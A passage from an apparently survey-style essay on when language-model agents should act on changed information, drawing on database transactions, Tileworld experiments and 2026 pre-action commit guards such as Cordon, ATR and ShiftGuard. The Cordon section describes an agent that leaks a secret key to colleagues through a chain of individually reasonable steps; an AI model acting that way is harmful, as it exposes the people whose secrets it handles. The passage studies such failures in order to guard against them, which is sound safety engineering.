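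Being able to reuse work also changes when an agent should defer. If good record-keeping cut the cleanup after a half-loaded batch from 15 minutes to 5, the record-moving agent with ten records left should finish the batch only if it thought the report less than 25% likely to be true, down from 75%.

The evidence covers only a few models, all now old, and Chowdhury wrote or generated the changes of mind instead of collecting them from users. The method also relies heavily on a single classification. If the model mistakes a new location for an extra request, the program will keep every outdated result. A missing dependency can have the same effect. Treating a step with unknown dependencies as dependent on everything is safe, but the agent then has to redo more work.

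The method also doesn't handle requests that are still running when the user changes their mind, or tools whose effects the agent can't undo. If the agent has already paid for a downtown hotel when the user asks for one near the airport, discarding that result removes the hotel from the plan but doesn't cancel the booking.

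## What database transactions offer an agent, and where they fall short

A paid hotel booking is a problem for Chowdhury's method because its effect lies outside the agent's own records. Database engineers have dealt with a similar problem for decades, because a program that changes shared data can fail halfway, or somebody else can change the data first. In 2026, several groups adapted these database solutions for language-model agents.

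### Four properties of a transaction

Gray (1981), in *The Transaction Concept*, defined a transaction by three properties: atomicity, consistency and durability. In 1983, Haerder and Reuter, in *Principles of Transaction-Oriented Database Recovery*, added isolation and used the initials ACID for the set:

- Atomicity: either all of a transaction's changes reach the database or none do.
- Consistency: a transaction that commits leaves the data obeying the database's rules.
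- Isolation: transactions running at the same time can't see one another's unfinished work.
- Durability: once a transaction commits, its results survive any later failure.

If each batch is an atomic transaction, the record-moving agent no longer has to choose between finishing the thirteenth batch and leaving it half-written. It can write the last ten records, check the report about dates, and then either commit the batch or discard it. The agent defers its response to the report until it is ready to commit, and no bad record from the batch reaches the new database before then.

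Durability makes the moment of commit important. Haerder and Reuter point out that once a faulty transaction has committed, only another transaction that counteracts it can remove its effects.

### When an accurate picture gives a wrong result

*A Critique of ANSI SQL Isolation Levels* (Berenson, Bernstein and colleagues, 1995) defined snapshot isolation, which many databases use. Each transaction reads the data as it stood when the transaction started, plus its own changes. If another transaction has since committed a change to any item that this one also changed, the database aborts this one when it tries to commit.

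An agent following the same policy would ignore all new information until the end of the current unit of work, then check only whether anyone else had changed what it was about to change.

*Serializable Snapshot Isolation in PostgreSQL* (Ports and Grittner, 2012) shows how this can go wrong. Alice and Bob are the only doctors on call, and at least one must stay on. Each asks to go off call, and a program approves the request if it finds at least two doctors on call.

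| Step | Alice's transaction | Bob's transaction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Finds two doctors on call | |
| 2 | | Finds two doctors on call |
| 3 | Takes Alice off the list | |
| 4 | | Takes Bob off the list |
| 5 | Commits | |
| 6 | | Commits |

Now nobody is on call. If the transactions had run one after the other, the second would have found only one doctor on call and made no change. The database's check doesn't catch this, because one transaction changed Alice's entry and the other changed Bob's. This kind of error is called write skew.

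Both snapshots were accurate when the transactions took them. Bob's request depended on Alice being on duty, which his transaction read but didn't change. Agents can make the same mistake. The record-moving agent might delete the old copies because the new database holds the records, while a second agent empties the new database because the old one still has its copies.

Write skew is still a concern in current systems. *Aurora DSQL* (2026) describes a database that offers only snapshot isolation and gives customers tools to prevent write skew themselves. For example, a designer could make every request to go off call update one shared entry, so that two simultaneous requests conflict. This works only if the designer foresees the problem. Ports and Grittner describe the Wisconsin courts, where more than 20 programmers were writing new queries and nobody could feasibly work out which combinations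 might interfere.

### Rechecking what a decision depended on

One remedy is for each transaction to lock everything it reads or writes until it commits, so nobody can take Alice off the list while Bob's transaction is relying on her. Locks keep a premise true, but anyone else who wants to change the same data has to wait.

Another is optimistic concurrency control, in which a transaction reads data and prepares its changes without locks, then checks that nothing it read has changed before writing them. Bob's transaction would fail this check. On a second attempt, it would find that he was the only doctor left and keep him on call. For an agent, the corresponding policy is to prepare an action in full and have a commit guard recheck all its premises just before the action takes effect.

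PostgreSQL, a widely used database, takes a related approach. It runs transactions on snapshots and checks for a pattern of overlapping reads and writes that every such error contains. When it finds the pattern, it aborts a transaction, sometimes unnecessarily. In Ports and Grittner's tests, performance was less than 7% lower than with plain snapshot isolation.

Optimistic methods suit short tasks much better than long ones. Suppose that something the agent has read changes at random, once every ten minutes on average, and that any change forces it to start again. The probability that an attempt lasting $t$ minutes succeeds is

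$$P(\text{no change}) = e^{-t/10}$$

A one-second transaction succeeds 99.8% of the time, but a 30-minute task succeeds only 5% of the time. If the agent checks only at the end, it needs about 20 attempts, which take ten hours. Berenson and colleagues similarly warned that under snapshot isolation, a long update competing with many short ones will probably abort.

If the agent splits the same task into 30 one-minute batches and commits each one separately, it needs about 33 minutes. But this estimate assumes that a change affects only the current batch. The message about dates may mean that the first twelve batches, which the agent has already committed, are wrong too.

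### Promises and compensation

Some tasks change several databases, and the changes must all commit or all abort. In two-phase commit, a coordinating program first sends each database a request to prepare. A database that agrees guarantees that it will be able to commit, even if it crashes and restarts. If every database agrees, the coordinator tells them all to commit, and otherwise it tells them all to abort. Once a database has agreed, it may not abort on its own, because the others may already have committed.

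Before it promises to commit, an agent in this position can act on news by refusing to prepare. Once it has promised, it has to wait for the coordinator's decision before acting on the news. Even a stop order shouldn't make it break the promise, although it can stop taking on new work. If the coordinator fails, the agent may wait indefinitely, so designers should keep the time between promise and decision as short as possible.

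*SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposes splitting work that takes too long for a single transaction into a saga, a sequence of short transactions that commit one at a time. If the sequence can't continue, the database runs compensating transactions to make up for the steps already committed. An agent that has booked a flight and a hotel and then learns that the meeting is off would cancel both.

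*A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* explains that compensation leaves the database in a consistent state but doesn't restore its earlier state, because the effects of other transactions that relied on the cancelled one remain. Suppose a colleague has booked a seat on the same flight to travel with the first passenger. Cancelling the first passenger's booking leaves the colleague with a ticket they may no longer want.

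| Mechanism | Corresponding policy for an agent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot isolation | Ignore news until the unit ends, then check for changes to the same items | Misses premises that have changed |
| Locking | Prevent others from changing the premises until the unit ends | Makes everybody else wait |
| Optimistic concurrency control | Prepare the action, then recheck everything it relied on | Long tasks may almost never pass |
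| Two-phase commit | Accept news until promising to commit, then hold it until the joint decision | The decision may never come |
| Saga | Respond between steps and compensate for finished ones | Some effects have no full remedy |

### Holding back a whole task

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) puts a program between an agent and its tools and treats a whole task as one transaction. When the agent edits a file, the program changes a private copy, which the agent can read back as if the edit were real. When the agent sends a message, the program holds it in an outbox. At the end of the task, the program examines everything the agent did, including which results it derived from which earlier ones. The program then either applies the edits and sends the messages, or discards them all.

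The commit rule is

$$\text{commit}(T) \Rightarrow \text{valid}(T, C_t) \wedge \text{staged}(E) \wedge \text{recoverable}(W, D)$$

Here $T$ is the task, $E$ is its external effects, and $W$ and $D$ are the data it has written and deleted. $C_t$ consists of the user's intent, the agent's authority and the system's policy at time $t$. A user who changes their mind before the commit can therefore make the whole task invalid, even if every step was right when the agent took it.

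In one paper's main example, an agent investigating an outage reads a log containing a secret key, summarizes the log and drafts a message to colleagues. Each step is reasonable, but together they leak the key.

Chen and colleagues tested 45 workflows that each contained a violation of this general kind. An unprotected agent committed the violation in every workflow. Checks modelled on existing defenses prevented 14 of the violations, and Cordon prevented all 45. On two benchmarks of ordinary tasks, agents using Cordon did about as well as agents without it. This is good evidence for examining a task as a whole, though Chen and colleagues designed the workflows themselves. The violations involved secrets, sensitive files and mass deletions, so the tests don't show how well Cordon handles a user who changes their mind.

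An outbox also doesn't help when the agent needs a reply to finish the task. If the agent has to ask a customer which hotel they prefer, it must send the email before it can continue. The designer then has to split the task at that point and treat sending the email as a separate commit.

*Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) restates all four ACID properties for agents and applies them to smaller units. The paper's data-analysis agent explores the data, runs code and validates the result. If validation fails, it tries again, and the failed attempt stays out of its workspace and memory.

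Part of the validation tests whether the code depends on what the agent found while exploring. A small language model estimates how probable the code is with and without those findings. If the two estimates are close, the agent probably didn't base the code on the findings, so it tries again.

On KramaBench, a set of 104 data-analysis tasks, this agent scored 74.6%, compared with 64.0% for Anthropic's Claude Code running the same model. With a stronger model, the scores were closer, at 77.4% and 74.2%. When Sun and colleagues let failed attempts into the agent's workspace and memory, its score in one of the benchmark's six subject areas fell from 90.0% to 78.3%. This suggests that an agent does better if it checks a result before believing it. But the comparison covers only one subject area, and scores on the same task varied considerably between runs.

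### Must every input still hold?

*When AI Agents Commit* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a purchasing agent that reads stock levels, a supplier's certificate, the spending policy and a manager's approval before it proposes an order. A database can protect only the data it manages. The certificate's issuer may revoke it without changing the file. He and Yu therefore record the certificate's contents separately from the fact that it was current.

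They distinguish two guarantees:

- Under the strict guarantee, every input that the agent saw while reasoning must still hold when the order commits.
- Under the weaker one, inputs may have changed, but the order must be acceptable under the current ones.

Suppose the limit falls from £100 to £90 while an agent is waiting to refund £80. The change is benign because the new limit still allows £80, but the strict guarantee blocks the refund and the agent has to start again. The weaker guarantee lets the refund through, but somebody has to write a rule that distinguishes benign changes from invalidating ones.

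That rule has to consider all the inputs together. Suppose the agent proposes an order for 50 units when 20 are already outstanding and the limit is 100. If the outstanding total rises to 45, the order still fits, since 50 + 45 = 95. If only the limit changes, falling to 80, the order still fits, since 50 + 20 = 70. If both change, the order would bring the total to 95, over the limit of 80. A program that checked each change separately, using the old value of the other input, would approve the order anyway.

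Both guarantees also require the inputs to stay valid from the check until the commit. For inputs outside the database, He and Yu have the issuer reserve them, for example by promising not to withdraw an approval until the order commits or aborts. An expiry date isn't enough, because the issuer might revoke the approval early. As in two-phase commit, a lost message doesn't end the reservation. The issuer releases it only when it has proof that the order can no longer commit, so the reservation can last indefinitely.

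In a simulation where inputs changed during 20% of transactions, 80.1% of orders committed under the strict guarantee and 92.8% under the weaker one. The checks added an average of 3.22 milliseconds, compared with 1.4 seconds of simulated reasoning. He and Yu report that neither version approved an invalid order, but they list as a success an order for 60 units that was approved with 45 outstanding and a limit of 80. The total would be 105, so either the program or the report of the test is wrong.

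They also prove that, for any such check, if a valid case and an invalid case look identical to the program making the check, it can't approve the valid one without sometimes approving the invalid one. The program needs information that distinguishes the cases, and more careful reasoning doesn't help.

### Believing that an order went through

The clearest technical case for deferring a belief concerns the agent's own actions. An agent submits an order, records "order placed" and carries on. If the database then aborts the transaction, the agent believes in an order that doesn't exist and may tell a customer to expect a delivery. He and Yu call this mistake premature belief activation.

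One proposed remedy is for the agent to keep its belief that an order went through tentative until it has a durable receipt. The database commits the receipt in the same transaction as the order, so neither can exist without the other. If the transaction aborts, the agent drops the belief.

Sometimes the connection fails before an answer arrives, and the agent can't tell whether the order went through. Assuming it failed is also a mistake, because the agent might order twice. He and Yu treat this case as a separate state, "outcome unknown". The agent looks up the order by its identification number or resubmits it under the same number. If the first attempt succeeded, the database returns the existing receipt instead of placing a second order.

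The agent can use the waiting list of pairs $(p, e)$ here, with $p$ as "the order is placed" and $e$ as the arrival of the receipt. Until the receipt arrives, the agent can still plan on the order succeeding, as Shoham's traveler plans on being in Paris. It can draft the delivery notice, but it shouldn't send it.

He and Yu prove that an aborted order can never lead to an active belief if every way of activating the belief requires a receipt. That condition is hard to meet in a language-model agent, because once the model has written "I have placed the order", it will read that sentence again at every later step, whatever the official record contains. The harness should therefore report "submitted, not yet confirmed" when the agent makes the request. A receipt proves only that the order is in the company's database, and the supplier may not have received it.

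### Where the comparison with databases fails

Transactions let a database discard uncommitted changes, but they can't undo an email that has been sent. Cordon can hold an email in its outbox, but after sending it, Cordon can only record what happened and support a correction. The recipient may already have acted on the email by then. When an action can't be undone, any deferral has to come before it.

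A database also records which entries a transaction read. A language model has no such record, because anything in its context or training might have influenced its reasoning. He and Yu record everything the agent was shown and leave its training out of the guarantee. Recording too much is safe, but it makes the strict guarantee harder to satisfy. If each input independently has a 1% chance of changing, an agent that has seen 50 inputs passes the check 61% of the time, and one that has seen 200 passes 13% of the time, even if only three inputs mattered.

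An agent can't hold locks throughout a long task either. If it locked the customer database for an afternoon, the sales staff couldn't work. Haerder and Reuter had in mind transactions lasting between ten milliseconds and a second, and they accepted that design work lasting days or weeks couldn't be atomic. In He and Yu's approach, the agent reasons without locks and takes them only for the final check and commit. But if that check fails, trying again can take much longer than in an ordinary database, because the agent may have to repeat all its reasoning. It may also propose something different the second time.

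Finally, a database cannot check whether the goal is still right. Consistency means only that the data obeys the rules someone has written, so if the company has cancelled the new database, the remaining batches can still satisfy those rules and commit. Cordon's commit rule does include the user's current intent, but a person or another program has to keep that intent up to date. If the cancellation is still in an unread message when the task ends, Cordon will check the work against the old goal and approve it.

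## Simulated agents that reconsider often or rarely

A commit guard works only at the last moment, but a plan can go wrong long before then. How often an agent should reconsider its plan depends partly on the task, and researchers have studied this question in simulations since 1990.

Most of these simulations use Tileworld. *Introducing the Tileworld* (Pollack and Ringuette, 1990) describes a simulated robot that pushes tiles into holes on a grid to earn points. Holes appear and disappear while the robot moves and thinks. The experimenter can set how fast the world changes and how readily the robot reconsiders. Pollack and Ringuette expected the robot's best setting to depend largely on the world it was in.

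Their robot has a simple version of the filter override. A new hole reopens deliberation only if it is worth more than the current one by a set threshold. Cariani calls this kind of rule too task-specific, but it gives experimenters a single number to adjust. Raising the threshold makes the robot more committed to its plan.

### Bold and cautious agents

Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, simplified the grid by removing the tiles, so the agent scores by reaching a hole before it disappears. The agent always knows, without effort, where every hole is, and it plans a route to one hole at a time.

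They measured an agent's effectiveness, which is its score divided by the highest possible score. They varied the rate of change, which is how many steps the world takes for each step of the agent, and the planning time, which is how long the agent must stand still to make a plan. They compared a bold agent, which replans only at the end of its plan, with a cautious agent, which replans after every step, and one in between, which replans after every four steps.

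To see how much planning can slow an agent down, suppose a hole is ten steps away and nothing changes during the walk. The table gives the total time each agent takes to reach the hole.

| Agent | Planning costs 4 | Planning costs 1 | Planning is free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 14 | 11 | 10 |
| Replans every four steps | 22 | 13 | 10 |
| Cautious | 50 | 20 | 10 |

In the experiments, the bold agent was the most effective when planning took 4 time units. As planning time fell, the more cautious agents caught up in fast-changing worlds, where plans go out of date sooner.

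All three agents replan on a schedule, whether or not anything has happened. Kinny and Georgeff also tested agents that replan in response to particular events. Replanning when the target hole disappeared helped a great deal. Without this rule, a bold agent whose hole vanishes after two of the ten steps walks another eight steps to an empty square. Replanning whenever a new hole appeared was worse than ignoring all change, except in worlds that changed very fast. A bold agent that also replanned when its target disappeared beat the more cautious agents at every rate of change tested.

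When the target disappears, the change is invalidating because the rest of the walk becomes pointless. A new hole is a benign change, since the old plan will still earn its points. Many new holes are no better than the current target, so the agent often spends time planning and then continues as before. In a very fast world, the target has often gone by the time a new hole appears, which probably explains the exception.

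The winning agent is close to Rao and Georgeff's single-minded agent, which keeps an intention until it succeeds or no longer believes it can. An equivalent record-moving agent would keep loading batches while watching for a few specific events that would make the remaining work worthless.

### When commitment helps most

The robot in the first Tileworld had little to deliberate about, because it had only one kind of goal and earned the same points however it filled a given hole. Pollack's *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy* therefore used a richer version. Tiles and holes have shapes, and the robot earns more for matching them. It can carry several tiles, but this burns fuel faster, and it has to refuel at a gas station. It can also stockpile tiles at particular places.

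Pollack tested 14 levels of commitment at 11 rates of change, running each combination 51 times for 80,000 time units. More committed agents tended to score higher. The most committed agent's advantage over the least committed one grew as the world changed faster, peaked at an intermediate rate, and then shrank, but never became negative. The advantage was statistically significant at every rate except the slowest and the fastest.

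Pollack explains the peak by two opposing effects. In a slow world, few new options appear and the agent has time to consider them, so ignoring them saves little. A faster world produces more options and leaves less time for each one, which makes commitment more useful. But the agent also completes a smaller share of its possible tasks, so each missed opportunity matters more. In the fastest world, both agents scored very poorly.

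Making an agent more committed stopped improving its score beyond a certain point, and making it less committed eventually stopped lowering it, so a designer may not need to find an exact threshold. The experiment didn't separately vary the resources that thinking required, so it doesn't show how low they would have to be before the less committed agent did better.

### Agents that choose for themselves

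A designer who doesn't know how fast the world will change can't tell in advance whether a bold or a cautious agent will do better. Schut and Wooldridge built an adaptive agent that decides before each step whether to reconsider. It uses a simplified form of the value of computation, the distance rule that Cariani criticizes, and keeps walking if

$$d < \frac{\bar{d}}{n}$$

and deliberates otherwise. Here $d$ is the distance to its target, $\bar{d}$ is the average distance from the agent to a square on the grid, and $n$ is the number of holes it expects to have appeared since it last deliberated. Suppose the target is 6 steps away and the average distance is 9. If the agent expects one new hole, it keeps walking, because 6 is less than 9. If it expects two, it reconsiders, because 6 is more than 4.5.

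This rule makes the agent bold in slow worlds and more cautious in fast ones. Suppose planning is free, a new hole appears every $g$ steps, and the average distance stays the same throughout the walk. After $t$ steps toward a hole that was $D$ steps away, the agent expects $t/g$ new holes and has $D-t$ steps left. It therefore reconsiders if

$$t(D-t) > g\bar{d}$$

The left side is largest halfway through the walk, so the agent reconsiders on the way only if $D$ is greater than about $2\sqrt{g\bar{d}}$. If the average distance is 9, the agent reconsiders only on walks of more than 6 steps when a new hole appears at every step, and more than 12 when one appears every 4 steps. When one appears every 16 steps, the threshold is 24 steps. No walk on a 20-by-20 grid is that long, so the agent behaves exactly like a bold one.

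Schut and Wooldridge compared this agent with a bold and a cautious one on a 20-by-20 grid, at rates of change from 1 to 80. Each hole lasted between 240 and 960 world steps. At a rate of 60, that is only 4 to 16 agent steps, while two random squares are about 9 steps apart.

When planning took no time, the bold agent beat the cautious one up to a rate of about 28, and the cautious agent did better above that. The adaptive agent beat both at every rate.

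Good's theorem implies that thinking that uses no time or other resources shouldn't hurt an ideal reasoner on average. The cautious agent can still perform poorly in slow worlds because these agents aren't ideal. They head for the nearest hole without planning which one to visit afterwards, so a switch that looks good now may leave the agent badly placed for its next target.

The adaptive agent's lead over the bold one shrank as the planning cost rose, until at a cost of 4 the two were about equally effective, though the adaptive agent made far fewer moves. Schut and Wooldridge conclude that the adaptive agent was still better. That is reasonable if moving uses fuel, but choosing when to reconsider no longer earned the agent noticeably more points.

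The agent also reconsidered earlier when planning took longer. Schut and Wooldridge explain that more can change in the world when the agent spends longer planning. Their general account also subtracts a penalty for thinking, but the two estimates the agent compares in Tileworld leave this out. This may be why the agent lost its lead.

### Comparison with optimal policies

An agent can outperform its rivals and still be far from optimal. Simari and Parsons, in *On Approximating the Best Decision for an Autonomous Agent*, tried to measure how far agents fall short by treating Tileworld as a Markov decision process, a model that lists every state of the world, every action, and the probability and reward of each result. Solving the model gives an optimal policy, which specifies the best action in each state. An agent with this policy never has to decide whether to reconsider, because it looks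 up the best action at every step.

Unfortunately, the number of states grows extremely quickly. On a grid with $n$ squares on each side, the agent can be in any of $n^2$ places, and each square may or may not contain a hole, so there are

$$n^2 \times 2^{n^2}$$

states. That is about a million for a 4-by-4 grid, 839 million for a 5-by-5 grid, and more than $10^{16}$ for a 7-by-7 grid. Simari and Parsons estimated that a computer with reasonable resources could solve the problem exactly only up to a size of 4 or 5.

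For larger grids, the agent used approximations. In some, it considered only the nearest one, two or three holes. In another, it combined the solutions for four overlapping 4-by-4 grids into a 7-by-7 window that moved with it.

On the 7-by-7 grid, the best approximation, which used the three nearest holes, beat Schut and Wooldridge's adaptive agent even when planning took the adaptive agent no time. On the 20-by-20 grid, the adaptive agent did far better in slow worlds and was never worse, even though each plan took it 2 time units. In the fastest worlds, the scores were close.

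The result on the larger grid is partly due to the agent with the moving window seeing only three squares in each direction, while the adaptive agent saw the whole grid. Simari and Parsons describe the work as preliminary and their approximations as somewhat crude, so a better approximation might do well on larger grids too.

In a later paper, *On the relationship between MDPs and the BDI architecture*, Simari and Parsons (2006) show how an agent with intentions can fall short of the optimum. They prove that if the agent always picked the best goal and the best plan for reaching it, its plans would follow the optimal policy, apart from ties. But an agent with intentions usually picks a goal before planning how to reach it, when it hasn't yet worked out what resources the goal will require or how likely it is to succeed.

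van Zee and Icard combined the two approaches in a Tileworld that changes over time. Their agent can either act on its current policy or stop to compute a new one, and the task is to learn when to do which. An agent with an optimal policy for a fixed set of rules therefore still has to decide when to reconsider if the rules themselves change.

### What Tileworld leaves out

The experiments are good evidence that the best amount of reconsideration depends on how long planning takes and how fast the world changes. The exact figures don't carry over to other tasks. For example, the result that cautious agents overtake bold ones at a rate of change of 28 comes from one particular grid where planning took no time. Pollack acknowledges that Tileworld is highly artificial, and that its designers gave up realism so they could control one factor at a time.

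The agent's goals are also fixed. In the richer version, the robot has several kinds of task, but they all contribute to the same score, and nobody tells it to stop or gives it a different goal. The results therefore apply to new information about the world and don't show whether an agent should accept a new goal.

Abandoning a plan does little harm in Tileworld. An agent that turns away from a hole loses the steps it has walked, but it can stop safely on any square. This makes frequent reconsideration look better than it would in a task where switching partway causes damage, such as leaving a batch half loaded or a crane holding a load. A cautious agent's success in a fast-changing world is therefore weak evidence for interrupting such a task.

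Finally, the agents in Kinny and Georgeff's and Schut and Wooldridge's experiments see everything correctly and instantly, so they can check their target at every step without losing time. A false report that the target has disappeared could slow an agent down by making it replan. Suppose the agent is two steps from its hole when it wrongly concludes that the hole has gone. If planning takes 4 time units and the next hole is ten steps away, the agent will take 14 time units to score instead of 2. The experiments don't show how reliable such reports need to be for replanning when the target disappears to remain worthwhile.

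*Robots with the Best of Intentions* (Parsons, Pettersson and colleagues, 1999) uses a more realistic setting with moderately noisy sensors. A simulated robot, Milou, must collect potato crisps from rooms A and B and take them to a laboratory. One program steers Milou and rates its current route from 0 to 1, and another decides where it should go next.

Milou heads for room A and finds the door closed, so the rating drops to 0. The steering program finds another way in through a cluttered corridor, but rates it only 0.2. The other program then reconsiders and sends Milou to room B first. When Milou comes back, the door is still closed. The program reconsiders again, but B is done and no better option remains, so Milou takes the corridor.

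Parsons and colleagues deliberately delayed passing the rating to the program that chooses the destination, so the steering program had time to solve a problem itself before the other program reconsidered the whole plan. If the steering program had found an easy detour around the closed door, Milou could have kept its destination. They report only one simulated run, which illustrates the idea but doesn't show how long the delay should be.

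## Controlled tests of checks made just before an action

Unlike a simulated robot's moves, some of an agent's actions can't be reversed, such as a refund the customer has already spent. Several experiments in 2026 changed something between an agent's decision and its action to test what a commit guard should check before letting the action through.

### Five changes to one refund

Lyu and colleagues built a guard called ATR and illustrate it with the £80 refund described earlier. The agent's case for paying has five premises: the order arrived, it had a defect, nobody has refunded it yet, £80 is within the agent's limit, and the agent has authority to issue refunds. While the agent waits for approval, one of five things changes:

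| Change | Effect on the premises | ATR's response |
|---|---|---|
| The customer's display name changes | None | Refresh: update the name and go ahead |
| The limit falls from £100 to £90 | £80 is still within the limit | Keep: go ahead unchanged |
| Somebody corrects the order to show no defect | The defect premise is now false | Replan: reconsider what to do about the order |
| The limit falls from £100 to £50 | £80 is over the limit | Block |
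| Another worker issues the refund | The order already has a refund | Block |

Each change gives a new version number to something the agent has read, which Lyu and colleagues call a version conflict. If the change also makes a premise false or impossible to verify, it is a decision conflict too. The new name and the £90 limit cause only version conflicts. An ordinary version check can't distinguish these two changes from the other three.

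When a premise fails, whether to replan or block depends on a label the designer gave the premise in advance. Premises about safety, authority or irreversible effects should block the action if they fail or if ATR can't check them, for example because the policy server is down.

ATR stores links from each item the agent read to the decisions that relied on it, and from those decisions to the pending action. If the limit changes, ATR looks up the pending actions that depend on the limit and rechecks the affected premises against current values. It checks again just before the action, in case it missed a notification.

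Conditions can still change between this last check and the payment. ATR therefore passes the version numbers it checked to the payment database, which rejects the refund if any of them is out of date. This works only for items the database can compare. Lyu and colleagues repeated one sequence 100 times in which the refund policy changed just after ATR's check. The database paid every refund when it compared only the order's version, even though the new policy prohibited them, and rejected every refund when it also compared the policy's version.

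### What 210,000 runs establish

The main experiment applied five changes each to a refund, a cloud service repair and a purchase, making 15 cases. Lyu and colleagues ran each case 14,000 times, for 210,000 runs. With no check, the program released 126,000 invalid actions, or 60%. A guard that aborted after any version change released none, but it forced replanning in all 84,000 runs where the original action was still safe. ATR released no invalid actions and never forced replanning when the original action was still safe.

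The 60% is the share of cases in which the change was invalidating, nine of 15. Lyu and colleagues also wrote the premises by hand, used the same rules to define the right answers, and ran no language model. The perfect score shows that ATR applies its rules correctly, but not that anyone could write a complete set of rules for a real task.

A guard that rechecked every premise was as accurate as ATR but slower. With 4,093 recorded items, it took 2.6 milliseconds and ATR took 0.009. That difference hardly matters to an agent that spends several seconds reasoning before each action. ATR's selective rechecking would save more if a check meant asking a manager whether an approval still stood. In a smaller test with saved and resumed tasks, ATR checked an average of 0.6 premises per change, compared with 6 for the full recheck.

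In a more informative test, Lyu and colleagues randomly deleted the only link to a critical premise in 1%, 5% or 10% of unsafe cases. ATR released 0.95%, 5.05% and 9.97% of the unsafe actions, respectively, so almost every missing link led to a mistake. As with Chowdhury's dependencies, linking a decision to every input it might have used is safe but takes more work, and it doesn't help if nobody wrote down the premise.

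### Matched changes on a real database

*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) used a real PostgreSQL database to test guards on actions proposed by language models. Its test system, ShiftGuard, covers 16 operations on computer infrastructure, such as restarting a failed job, deleting an unused file or giving someone a new role. It pairs changes that invalidate a proposed action with benign changes that look similar.

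For example, an agent reads that a snapshot of some data has passed validation and proposes to promote it, which makes it the official copy. The snapshot's record is at version 17. Before the agent's write takes effect, one of three things happens:

- The snapshot fails a new validation, and its record moves to version 18.
- An audit updates the record without affecting validation, and the record also moves to version 18.
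- A monitoring program writes a note elsewhere, and the record stays at version 17.

Only the failed validation makes the promotion unsafe.

Zheng and colleagues collected 3,456 proposals from three small open models and replayed each one under every guard. They also ran scripted proposals that always named the correct action, and timed each change to arrive at the worst moment. The table shows the results for the scripted proposals.

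| The guard blocks the action if | Benign changes blocked | Safely completed, out of all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Anything in the system has changed | 100% | 29.0% |
| The record's version has changed | 80% | 38.1% |
| A listed safety condition is false | 0% | 74.4% |

All three guards blocked every unsafe write that the listed conditions covered, but they differed in how much safe work they prevented. On the models' own proposals, the safe completion rates were 34.1%, 41.7% and 73.3%.

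As with ATR, some of these figures follow from the design. The version check blocked 80% of benign changes because 80% of them altered the record's version. In a system where people mostly edit other records, it would block far fewer. The guard that checked conditions fell short of 100% only because it correctly blocked actions that some changes had made unsafe.

In another test, 16 programs kept changing records at random times while four scripted agents paused for 0.3 seconds between reading and writing. As the share of harmless changes rose from 10% to 70%, the version check went from needlessly blocking 4.8% of attempts to 45.5%. At 70%, the agents safely completed 77.8% of attempts with the guard that checked conditions, 33.5% with the version check, and 3.5% with the check for any change. Listing the safety conditions is therefore most worthwhile when there is a lot of harmless activity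 around the task.

The guard also has to check and write in a single operation. When a change arrived between the two steps, a program that checked the conditions and then wrote separately did no better than one with no check, and both made unsafe writes in 45.5% of the scripted runs. When changes came at random times, the rate for the separate check was at most 0.2%, presumably because few changes fell in the short gap between checking and writing. That rate might be acceptable for restarting a job, but not for deleting the only copy of a file.

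### Version numbers and confidence from the model

A version check requires the number of the version the agent read. If the model supplies that number, it may get it wrong. Suppose the snapshot is at version 17 but the model writes 18 in its proposal. If validation then fails and moves the record to version 18, the numbers match and the guard allows the promotion.

Across the 3,456 proposals, using the version numbers the models supplied led to unsafe writes on 4.9% of decisions. Most of these writes came from one model, Phi-4-mini, which gave the wrong version in 43.7% of its proposals and caused unsafe writes on 14.7% of its decisions. There were no unsafe writes when the surrounding program recorded the version at the time the model read it. This fix is easy and should work however capable the model is.

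The models' stated confidence was not a useful guard against unsafe actions. They put 87% of their proposals in the top tenth of the confidence scale, and their confidence separated safe actions from unsafe ones about as well as a coin toss. Two larger models, with 27 and 31 billion parameters, did no better. A model cannot lower its confidence in response to a change it hasn't seen.

What the guard tells the model after a block makes a large difference. Zheng and colleagues gave four small models different explanations after 1,839 blocks where no retry was safe:

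| What the model learned after the block | Tried the same action again |
|---|---|
| The version had changed, with a possibly outdated copy of the record | 48.2% |
| The version had changed, with the current record | 26.6% |
| A safety condition had failed, with the current record | 5.2% |
| Which condition had failed, with its current value | 1.6% |

The guard would stop these retries too, but each one wastes time. A guard that checks conditions can identify which one failed, while a version check shows only that something is different.

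### Reasons nobody listed

Both experiments favor asking whether the reason for acting still holds over asking whether anything has changed. But a guard can only check the reasons on its list. Zheng and colleagues tested five hazards that their listed conditions didn't cover:

- A file gained a new user after the agent had read that it had none.
- The approval for a new role expired.
- Somebody promoted a newer snapshot of the same data.
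- Another replacement of the same password or key had already begun.
- A pool of machines ran out of capacity for more workers.

The guard that checked conditions let all five through in every trial. The cruder guards stopped the expired approval, the newer snapshot and the replacement in progress, because each changed the record in question. They missed the new user and the lack of capacity because the database stored those in other tables.

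A version check therefore gives some protection against dangers nobody anticipated, but it also blocks a lot of safe work. As a compromise, the agent could rely on listed conditions for actions that are easy to undo. For irreversible actions, it could also look again whenever the record's version has changed. Neither group tested this combination.

A guard's list of conditions can easily be incomplete. Before the record-moving agent deletes the old copies, its guard might check that all 1,000 records have arrived and that nobody has edited the originals since. Both conditions could be true even if the billing software can't read any of the dates. If the agent hasn't yet seen the message about dates, nothing will prompt it to add a check that the software can read them.

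Adding a missing condition to a check may not be enough to make an action safe. Zheng and colleagues added a check for new users of a file before deleting it. The check caught users who had registered before it began, but missed every user whose registration was still in progress. The deletion became safe only when the guard and the program that registered new users had to take the same lock before proceeding. This added about 0.2 milliseconds and required changes to both programs.

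Removing conditions can help a designer find out which ones matter. Without the condition about permissions, the guard let through every case in which somebody withdrew permission. Removing the condition about data integrity did not let any more cases through, because another condition caught the same ones. When Zheng and colleagues removed both overlapping conditions, unsafe writes occurred.

### Software that finds the premises

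Listing the premises of every action by hand would take a lot of work, so two systems try to find them automatically. *StateMirror* (Shan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) parses the commands and code that a programming agent is about to run. For example, if a command runs a script called `reproduce.py`, StateMirror infers that the file must exist and looks for it.

The test of StateMirror used 2,508 labelled actions from failed runs by four real coding agents. Of the 1,401 actions with a false premise, StateMirror caught 72%, and 94% of its warnings were correct. Three language models acting as judges caught 45–54%, and 64–77% of their warnings were correct. StateMirror typically took 1.5 milliseconds, while the judges took more than 14 seconds.

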